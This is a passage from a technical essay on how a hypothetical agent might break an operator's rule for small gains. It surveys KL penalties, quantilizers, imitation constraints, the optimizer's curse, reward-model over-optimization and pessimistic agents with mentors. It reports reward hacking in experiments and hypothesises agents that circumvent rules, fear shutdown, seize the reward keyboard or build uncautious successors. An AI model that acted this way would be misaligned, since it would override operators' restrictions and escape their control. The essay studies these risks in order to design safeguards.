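A large enough gain outweighs the KL penalty. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a choice rule with a fixed limit, summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her "quantilizer" ranks the reference policy's actions by expected utility and keeps only the top fraction, q, measured by reference probability. It then picks one at random in proportion to the reference probabilities.

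No action can be more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. With q at 0.01, the migration agent uses the reserved server at most one time in 10,000, whether the gain is 0.001 or 0.5. By contrast, a KL-regularized agent with β at 0.001 is almost certain to use the server on the night when its own machine is failing.

The limit also protects against harms that nobody has described. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from action a. Taylor proves that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. The quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the reference policy to take any given action, so each action contributes at most 1/q times as much expected harm, and adding up the contributions gives the bound.

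No policy can achieve higher expected utility than a quantilizer while guaranteeing that expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, however harm is distributed across actions. A policy that made one action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does would break the guarantee if only that action were harmful. Every action therefore has a maximum probability, and an agent does best by giving the highest-scoring actions their maximum until the probabilities sum to 1, as a quantilizer does. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) finds that quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result when the part of the designers' values missing from the utility function can only lower an action's true worth.

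*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten, whereas a search for the most extreme apple might find only bad ones. But the paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, and a quantilizer depends heavily on that distribution. If the reference policy broke the rule 1 per cent of the time, and those plans scored highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would always break the rule.

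MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer, provided the reference policy would very rarely do so. That condition may hold for building a superintelligence. It is less plausible for a short script that picks the highest-scoring server, because human engineers write such scripts all the time.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. Suppose using the reserved server for one night does no harm, but using it two nights running destroys another team's data. If its choices are independent, the reference policy has a one in a trillion chance of doing this on a given pair of nights. A quantilizer that chooses afresh each night has a one in 100 million chance, which is 10,000 times as high. If the harm needed three nights, the ratio would be a million. If each use did separate harm, the ratio would stay at 100.

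The agent could instead quantilize over whole schedules, which would restore the limit of 100 for any sequence of actions. But over many nights, it could then improve only slightly per night on the reference policy. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends quantilization to repeated decisions, assuming that the harms are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy. That assumption excludes harms like the lost data, which come from combining individually harmless acts.

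### Extreme errors in the score

An agent can score much higher than the reference policy even when its KL divergence from that policy is low. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a reward as the sum of true utility and an error. They prove that some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence if the error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. These policies may be no more useful than the reference policy.

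Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t². Errors above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises that probability to one in 10,000 adds at least 100 to its average reward, yet diverges from the reference policy by only about 0.002 nats. If it uses errors above a billion instead, it can add the same 100 with a divergence of about 0.000002 nats. In the formula for the best policy, exp(S/β) grows faster than the reference probabilities shrink, so Z is infinite for every β and there is no best policy.

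If error and true utility are independent and have light tails, such as those of a normal distribution, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises expected true utility without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for text with exceptionally high scores. If a chat model gave the highest-scoring text they found in 1 per cent of its responses, it would diverge from its original policy by 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They warn that errors in future reward models may have heavier tails, and that error and true utility are probably not independent in practice.

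The migration agent cannot fail in this way, because its score never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounding the reward in general, since this leaves no extreme scores to exploit. But a bound does not help against an ordinary small gain like 0.001.

### An imitation of trusted people

The migration example assumes that the reference policy avoids the reserved server. Developers usually have only a model that predicts what trusted people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close to such a model may not keep an agent close to how those people would act.

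Suppose human engineers never use the server, but the model gives it a probability of one in a million. An agent that uses it every night diverges from the model by only 13.8 nats per night, while its divergence from the engineers is infinite. Training can leave the model with this small probability because it teaches the model to give reasonable probabilities to what people do, with much less pressure to give zero probability to what they never do.

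The gap matters most in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the engineers' behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the record so far, another behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues the agent's reward almost perfectly, so the imitator cannot use the record to distinguish the two before the event.

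If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. The agent can then adopt the second program's behaviour using about 14 nats in total, however long it continues. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

An agent can spread such a one-off penalty over many small gains. For example, an imitator might assign a one-in-a-million probability to the engineer using the server every night, and the rest to the engineer never using it. With β at 0.001, the odds of using the server rise only by a factor of 2.7 if the agent has one migration to do. If it has 20, and the penalty applies to the whole run, the habit is worth 0.02. The odds then rise by a factor of exp(20), and the agent adopts the habit with a probability of 99.8 per cent.

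Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They had tried a fixed penalty per token (a word or part of a word), but either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty kept it from learning. So they gave each agent a strict budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

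With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, so mutual silence was a safe way to collect reward. The agent used much of its budget on its first few responses, and staying silent after that required little further divergence. Agents with 10 nats did the same less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to theirs 85 per cent of the time.

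A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, the same as in the migration example with β at 0.0001. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data includes a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. The experiment supports their claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, uncharacteristic behaviour. It does not confirm their theoretical claim that near-optimal strategies are simple, and the ideal imitator in their proof is far more thorough than any real model.

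One proposal is to use a more cautious imitator, which asks for help when its plausible models of the engineers disagree, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### Other measures of distance

Measuring distance differently can make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that if designers limit total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, only actions that maximize the agent's utility become more likely, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

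Reversing the KL divergence also weakens the penalty. KL(π₀‖π) averages over the reference policy's choices instead of the agent's, so an action that the reference almost never takes adds little to it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that under this penalty the agent's policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once that strategy's lead, divided by β, passes a finite threshold. With β at 0.0001, the migration agent would use the reserved server 90 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent under the usual penalty.

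### KL penalties in language-model training

Recent experiments give mixed evidence that a KL penalty prevents reward hacking, which is getting a high training or test score in ways the designers did not intend. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a weaker AI judge and checked the results with a stronger one. The resulting policies showed similar reward hacking with no penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. This is consistent with an earlier finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that the penalty brought no measurable improvement by a stronger standard than the one used in training.

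A penalty can also preserve bad behaviour already in the reference policy. If a grader gives a correct answer and a hack the same score, g is zero, and the formula leaves their relative odds unchanged. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found this in an experiment where training without a strong penalty reduced the share of hacks. A stronger penalty removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The paper concludes that a penalty helps only if the original model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise produce.

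The penalty also cannot eliminate an option. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives some probability to every action the reference policy allows, and presents this as an advantage because it keeps the model's behaviour varied. The same property keeps every loophole in the reference policy available. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that, near the best policy, designers who want fewer bad outputs therefore have to accept a lower average return, once the return includes the penalty.

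Developers sometimes replace the reference policy during training, which loosens the constraint. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does this when the penalty begins to dominate and updates become too small. If training reached the best policy each time, every reset would multiply the odds of circumvention by another exp(g/β). Ten rounds with β at 0.001 would multiply them by about 22,000, the same as one round with β at 0.0001.

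Real training does not follow the formula exactly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with keeping the original one and dividing β by the round number. In theory, both should lead to the same policies, but resetting gave better results. The paper's explanation is that each new reference keeps the model near a region where the reward model is reliable.

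Other developers omit the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* reports that several groups had argued for removing it because models naturally move away from their starting point when they learn to reason step by step, but the paper recommends keeping it for models already fine-tuned on examples. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that the penalty made relatively little difference to the performance of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and inferred that the model had not moved far from its starting point.

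Without the penalty, β is zero and the maximizer's policy has the highest expected score. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to the expected-score objective itself, with a KL penalty only opposing that pressure. If a model trained without the penalty still does not take a gain of 0.001, the cause must be either how training searches for a policy or the score itself.

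## What if the apparent gain is an estimation error?

A real agent cannot calculate expected utilities exactly, so it has to estimate them. Even if its errors average zero across all its options, it will on average overestimate the one it chooses, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. An agent might therefore break a restriction because it estimates a gain where there is none.

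### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose three options are all worth 0, and an agent's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. This rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

For any number of options, n, the highest estimate is below v only if all n estimates are. The probability of that is F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the probability that a single estimate is below v. Differentiating gives the probability density of the highest estimate, and its average is

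E[highest] = ∫ v · n · F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(v) dv,

where f is the density of a single estimate. For a hundred options this comes to about 2.51.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that holds for any set of true values, equal or not. If A is the option with the highest estimate and B is the option that is truly best, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. A's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero, because B is the best option whatever the estimates turn out to be, so A's error must average zero or more.

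The overestimate shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave the average overestimate as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler corrected it in 2007 after a reader noticed an error in their simulation.

Errors that affect every option equally don't change which one the agent ranks first. If the migration agent misjudges the size of the database, for example, all its plans look better or worse together. But if it overestimates the gain from one loophole, that loophole can move to the top of the ranking.

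### A hundred untested ways around the rule

Suppose the migration agent has used its own machine so often that it knows the value of complying, 0.990. It has also thought of a hundred ways around the operators' instruction but has tested none of them. Their true values average 0.980 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the agent's estimates of them have independent errors with the same standard deviation. Both follow normal distributions. (The scores here are utilities without an upper limit, not probabilities, so an estimate can exceed 1.)

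The estimates vary more than the true values do, with a standard deviation of √(0.005² + 0.005²), or about 0.0071. The highest estimate therefore averages 0.980 + 2.51 × 0.0071 = 0.998. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from error, so on average half of the highest estimate's excess over 0.980 is error, and the corresponding true value averages only 0.989. A naive maximizer, which takes its estimates at face value, expects to gain 0.008 by breaking the rule but loses 0.001 on average.

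Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and combine it with a prior, meaning what the agent would have expected before making the estimate. With normal distributions, the corrected value is

prior mean + b · (estimate − prior mean), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true values and s is that of the errors. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean and pulls the noisiest ones furthest. In the example b is ½, so the best circumvention option has a corrected value of 0.989 on average, and the agent usually complies. It breaks the rule only when it gets an estimate above 1.000, which happens about one night in five, whereas the naive agent breaks the rule almost every night.

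Shrinkage works because the corrected value is the average true value of all options with the same estimate. Choosing an option for its high estimate adds no information, so it introduces no further bias. *SAGE* (2026) applies the correction to a search for better AI prompts, in which each round keeps the candidate with the largest measured improvement. It warns that this selection makes the sum of the measured improvements, 29.4 per cent, too optimistic.

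In the migration example, the correction changes the agent's choice because the agent knows much more about complying than about the alternatives. If every option had the same prior and equally large errors, shrinkage would lower the agent's expectations but leave the ranking unchanged. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objected that the curse leaves optimizers disappointed but no worse off than people who do not optimize. The naive agent does end up worse off than if it had complied, but only because it compares one well-tested plan with a hundred untested ones. An agent that had practised its loopholes as often as its compliant plans would not have this reason to be cautious.

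The example is consistent with the argument that a maximizer acts on any positive gain, because expected utility, properly calculated, already accounts for what an agent knows about its own errors. For the agent that shrinks its estimates, g is usually negative, so it complies. It will pass over many small gains that look real to an observer. The naive agent maximizes its raw estimates, and is in one way more worrying because it breaks the rule even when doing so works against its own goals.

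### More options and better estimates

The protection weakens as the agent considers more options. The table shows averages for the circumvention option with the highest estimate.

| Number of untested options | Estimate | True value | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.001 | −0.005 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.008 | −0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1.003 | 0.991 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

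A wider search increases the overestimate, but it also finds better options. With a thousand options, even the agent that shrinks its estimates to correct for the overestimate breaks the rule on about nine nights in ten, and it is right to expect a gain.

More accurate estimates have a similar effect. There is a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the original hundred options is truly better than complying, but the agent cannot tell which. If its errors had a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 0.005, the option it favoured would be worth 0.992 on average, and it would break the rule about seven nights in eight. Estimation error therefore offers less protection from a more capable agent, because it can search further and estimate values more accurately.

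### Where does the prior come from?

Ben-Haim's main doubt about the Bayesian remedy is that somebody has to supply the probabilities. The agent can estimate some of them from the options themselves. If the migration agent's hundred estimates average 0.980 with a standard deviation of 0.0071, and it knows that its errors have a standard deviation of 0.005, it can subtract the variance of the errors from the variance of the estimates to infer how much the true values vary. This is the idea behind hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler used. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls that he and his co-authors used it for much the same problem in a paper published a year after theirs.

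The correction works very well when the prior is right. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) simulated 10,000 experiments and kept only those with statistically significant results. Their raw estimates were too high on average, while the shrunk estimates stayed unbiased. But Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper with the same title, caution that Bayesian analysis depends on the choice of prior, arguably even more so for selected results.

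In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky explains that a search over a very wide range of options will tend to find any flaws in the agent's prior or in its beliefs about its own accuracy. He imagines five actions worth $10 each, which an agent can estimate to within about $2, and five worth −$20 each, for which the agent's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $100. An agent that ignores the difference in accuracy will choose one of the bad actions about nine times in ten.

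The migration agent can make a similar mistake even if it shrinks its estimates. Suppose ten of its hundred options involve persuading people, and its errors on those ten are four times as large as it believes. About 84 per cent of the time, at least one of the ten then gets an estimate above 1.000. The agent breaks the rule because it thinks it has allowed for error, but the option is worth only about 0.982.

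Even a perfect prior would correct only the agent's mistakes about its own goal. In the original migration example, shrinkage would not remove the gain of 0.001, because that gain is real. The harm to other teams is not an estimation error either. Yudkowsky likewise distinguishes an AI's estimate of its formal goal, which should improve as the AI learns, from the difference between that goal and what people value, which may not shrink.

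### Regressional Goodhart

The optimizer's curse also applies to the people who choose an agent's goal. Economists and AI researchers know the broader problem as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways it can happen:

- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it.
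- **Extremal:** selection reaches unusual cases where the measure and the goal no longer go together.
- **Causal:** intervening on the measure breaks its connection with the goal.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different goals exploits the measure.

In the simplest regressional case, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height. Tall players are better on average, but a team chosen only for height will be less exceptional in skill than in height. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

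Someone who uses a noisy measure to estimate something else can correct for the noise by shrinking their estimates toward the average. This correction doesn't apply to an agent whose goal is the measure itself, because the agent isn't using it to estimate anything else. For example, if a basketball team rewards its scout only for recruiting tall players, the scout won't be disappointed when some of them turn out to be clumsy.

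In regressional Goodhart, if the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in the measured reward. Maximizing the measured reward then produces a smaller gain than the one measured, but never lowers the expected true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and conclude that it cannot fully explain their own experiments, where the true reward eventually fell.

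### Over-optimization of reward models

The reward models that developers use to train language models are measures of this kind. Collecting enough human judgments to check one would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels, optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score, and then checked how those answers scored on the gold model. They optimized both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

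In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R = d · (α − β · d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. R is highest at d = α/(2β), and it is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

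Larger proxy models and more training data made the problem less severe. Using a larger language model to produce the answers made little difference. For models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This counts against the expectation that a more capable system will always exploit the same measure more, although neither model was very capable by later standards.

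Training a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, still leads to over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these direct methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimization as persisting in both approaches and in methods that only select among finished answers.

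More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimization a given reward model can support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, though log M fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase it by only 41 per cent. Their theory models optimization as choosing the best of many normally distributed rewards using noisy comparisons, much as the migration agent chooses among its hundred options. It implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

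*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) used real human ratings and much gentler optimization. It found that how much people gain depends on whether the answers with the highest proxy scores are good, as well as on the average correlation between the proxy and people's ratings. In a small training experiment, the gain was about half of what the ideal policy would have achieved at the same divergence.

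*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so the error does no harm. Errors matter when they favour particular answers, as the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier do. Depending on which answers they favour, the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall before it rises.

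*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning by reinforcement learning. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The KL divergence was still only about 0.007 nats at that point. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Training rewarded answers of that kind, so the higher score was not an estimation error by the model's own measure. A correction that only made the model better at predicting its score would not have fixed the problem.

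## Can pessimism about untested actions hold the agent back?

An agent that shrinks its estimates towards a prior still maximizes expected utility. A pessimistic agent also penalizes options for being uncertain, even if its estimates are right on average. It may therefore reject an option even when it correctly estimates that the expected gain is positive.

### Ranking options by a lower bound

The simplest pessimistic rule scores each option by

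estimate − k · uncertainty,

where the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the agent's error and k sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose k is 2, and the migration agent knows its own machine much better than the reserved server.

| Plan | Estimate | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own machine | 0.990 | 0.0003 | 0.9894 |
| Reserved server, little tested | 0.991 | 0.005 | 0.981 |
| Reserved server, well tested | 0.991 | 0.0003 | 0.9904 |

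The agent complies while it knows little about the server and breaks the rule once it knows the server as well as its own machine, even though the gain from breaking it is 0.001 in both cases.

The agent switches when its uncertainty about the server falls below 0.0008. If it learned only by counting successes and failures, its uncertainty would be 0.005 after about 360 runs on the server, and it would need about 14,000 runs to reach 0.0008. It will not do those runs itself, because it avoids the server, but it could get the same information from an accurate simulator or from other teams' logs.

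Even without more testing, the agent will break the rule if the gain exceeds the server's extra penalty of 2 × (0.005 − 0.0003) = 0.0094. The gain of 0.5 when its own machine is failing is well above that. The penalty works like a weight on compliance that shrinks as the agent learns.

Another pessimistic rule uses world models, which are hypotheses about how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The agent judges each option by the worst result that any plausible model predicts. Suppose it has three models, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, under which the server finishes the migration with probabilities of 0.993, 0.980 and 0.945. The average is 0.991, so a maximizer uses the server. A pessimist that adds models, starting with the most likely, until they cover more than 95 per cent of the probability keeps the first two, scores the server at 0.980 and complies. If it stops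 at 85 per cent, it keeps only the first model and scores the server at 0.993. Too little pessimism can make the agent rate the server higher than a maximizer would, because it ignores the unlikely bad cases.

### Pessimism as a way to perform better

Researchers developed much of the theory of pessimism to increase reward, not safety. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes how uneven records make the optimizer's curse worse, since a poor action tried only once may have the highest estimate by luck.

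Their remedy is to subtract a margin, Γ(a), from the estimate of each action a. Suppose every estimate is within its margin of the truth, and the agent picks the action with the highest lower bound. Then

true value of its choice ≥ lower bound of its choice ≥ lower bound of the best action ≥ true value of the best action − 2Γ(best action).

The agent therefore loses at most twice the margin of the best action, no matter how poorly the records cover the other actions. For tasks with several steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the expected sum of the margins the agent would meet by following the best policy. They also show that when rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, no method can do much better in the worst case.

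If using the reserved server is the migration agent's best action, its margin is 2 × 0.005 = 0.01, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.02 from complying. The actual loss is 0.001.

Pessimism is not the only defensible rule. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares a pessimist, which subtracts a margin from each option's estimated value, with an optimist, which adds one, and an agent that uses the estimate unchanged. In a one-step problem with a fixed list of options, all three have nearly the same worst-case loss. If the records cover only bad options, the pessimist picks one of them, while the optimist picks a good untested one. But this situation is rare. When five of ten options are chosen at random to be well tested, the pessimist has a better guarantee than the optimist at least 99.6 per cent of the time.

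An agent that can experiment has more reason for optimism, because trying an uncertain action provides information. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty reverses the sign of the bonus developers use to encourage exploration. If k were −2, the migration agent would score the little-tested server at 1.001 and its own machine at 0.9906, so it would break the rule because it knew so little about the server.

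### An agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case reasoning to safety. Their theoretical agent learns from rewards and can hand control to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step:

1. The agent takes its most probable world models until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief.
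2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward among those models.
3. It draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. If following the mentor looks better than its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor acts.

In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero.

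The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, Cohen and Hutter consider a second world model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before E can distinguish the two, so the second model's probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the first one's. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the second model in its set, and the worst-case value of causing E is zero. The agent then prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, the mentor acts.

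The probability that the agent never causes E before it has happened is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the probability the agent first gave to the true model. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee needs a β of 0.9999999.

For the migration agent, E could be running a job on the reserved server. If the human engineers who act as mentors never do that, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never will either, whether the gain is 0.001 or 0.5. Designers do not have to describe E, so the theorem also covers loopholes they have not thought of. This is an advantage over penalties, which leave the nearest unblocked strategy open.

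The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world models, that checking for E takes no more computation than those models allow, and that real rewards never fall to zero. Even if these assumptions hold, the agent could run only with a very simple set of models, because the calculations are otherwise intractable.

The protection also depends on what the mentor has done. If an engineer uses the reserved server once in an emergency and rewards continue, the agent can rule out the model in which using the server stops them. A narrower event, such as using the server when there is no emergency, might still be unprecedented.

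Pessimism also doesn't limit how often the agent repeats an action the mentor takes occasionally. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth ½. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. A quantilizer, by contrast, would have a fixed limit on how much more often than the mentor it could take any action.

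### A maximizer that fears novelty

An agent can also be cautious while maximizing ordinary expected reward. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior allows for a large loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes that trying something new could improve its rewards only slightly but might lead to that large loss.

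Suppose L is 1,999, so a permanent disaster would lower the agent's expected value by about 2,000. The agent would then reject a gain of 0.001 if it put the risk of disaster above one in two million, and a gain of 0.5 if it put the risk above one in 4,000. It is a maximizer, so it satisfies the argument's first premise, but it complies because its beliefs about untested actions make g negative.

If the agent's best policy has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take control at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that, for a large enough L, the agent will not be the first to cause any event that a short computer program can recognize. Each extra bit in that program doubles the L required, so an event that takes 20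 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times as large.

A still larger L extends the guarantee beyond the first occurrence, so one emergency use of the server would not necessarily free the agent to use it again. To cover the nth occurrence, L has to grow slightly faster than n.

Nobody can compute this agent exactly either. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks its caution, and that a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

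### How useful would a pessimist be?

An agent that avoids everything new will miss good discoveries as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the guarantee may stop the agent from achieving results that require abilities beyond the mentors'. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. In a post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting and would almost certainly be less likely to outperform humans.

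Any safe agent must give up some performance. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that an agent certain to approach the best possible performance in any computable environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

Cohen and Hutter reply that people often overlook patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, given what they have seen. An agent with β at 0.99 could exploit those patterns and still be cautious about the rest. It could plausibly outperform a human mentor this way, but the safety theorem may need a β much closer to 1, as in the example above, and far fewer patterns are that certain.

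### When compliance is the untested option

Pessimism favours familiar actions, which may be ones the operators forbid. Suppose the migration agent's own machine is new, and the agent's uncertainty about using it is 0.006. Compliance then scores 0.990 − 0.012 = 0.978, which is less than the server's 0.981, so the agent breaks the rule. The same could happen if the agent had used the server for a year before the operators reserved it. Similarly, an agent that had never been shut down might treat shutdown as dangerous because it is unfamiliar.

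If an agent is pessimistic enough, every option looks bad to it. *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes an adversary who can give a plausible account of how any action will end in disaster, which leaves the agent unable to act. The post proposes adding training data that shows some courses of action are fine, and giving the agent a mentor. For the migration agent, that would mean recording many compliant migrations, and some shutdowns, before relying on its caution. A mentor can step in when every option looks bad, but someone then has to be available whenever the operators change the rules.

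### Harms the agent understands well

Pessimism lowers an option's score only when the agent is uncertain how much utility the option will bring it. If the logs show that every use of the reserved server delays other teams by exactly an hour, the harm is certain, but the agent's utility function leaves it out. Once well tested, the reserved server therefore still scores 0.9904, and the agent chooses it. Jin and colleagues' guarantees also concern only the agent's reward. The theorems about unprecedented events cover harm to other people only when that harm is new.

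Cohen and Hutter suggest that pessimism could help if the agent is unsure what its reward measures. In one world model, reward might depend on a number somebody types at a keyboard, and in another, on whether the operators are satisfied. Seizing the keyboard would earn high reward under the first model and low reward under the second, so a pessimistic agent that considers both would leave the keyboard alone. They offer this as a motivation for pessimism and do not claim to have settled the matter. Pessimism would stop protecting the keyboard if the agent became confident enough in the first model to drop the second.

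A more direct remedy is to have a separate system estimate how likely specific harms are. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that statements are true, given a fixed body of data. Its training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. The data distinguish established facts from claims people have made, so the system learns to judge whether a claim is true instead of imitating the person who made it.

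Bengio and colleagues want this predictor to be cautious, meaning it should rarely be confident when an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data would not be. With a tolerance of 0.02, for example, the predictor would fail if it put the probability of harm below 1 per cent when the ideal reasoner put it above 2 per cent. They argue that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough computation. Unlike the lower bound, this kind of caution aims for an accurate probability, and designers add any safety margin afterwards.

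The predictor can then serve as a guardrail by blocking any action that raises the log-odds of harm too far above those of doing nothing. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. In the earlier example, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of running on the reserved server even if it does nothing. Using its own machine raises the log-odds by 4.6, and using the shared queue raises them by 8.3. A limit of 6 would allow the first plan and block the second, along with deliberate use of the server. The agent could still do its job, whereas the strictest absolute constraint made it do nothing.

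Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under stated conditions, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training, multiplied by how far training can increase that share. They give reasons to expect this product to be small but have not measured it. The proof covers only the predictor's own hidden goals, not hazards missing from its data or the safety of an agent built around it. As with Barrington's vetoer, such an agent might still propose harmful plans that the guardrail fails to recognize.

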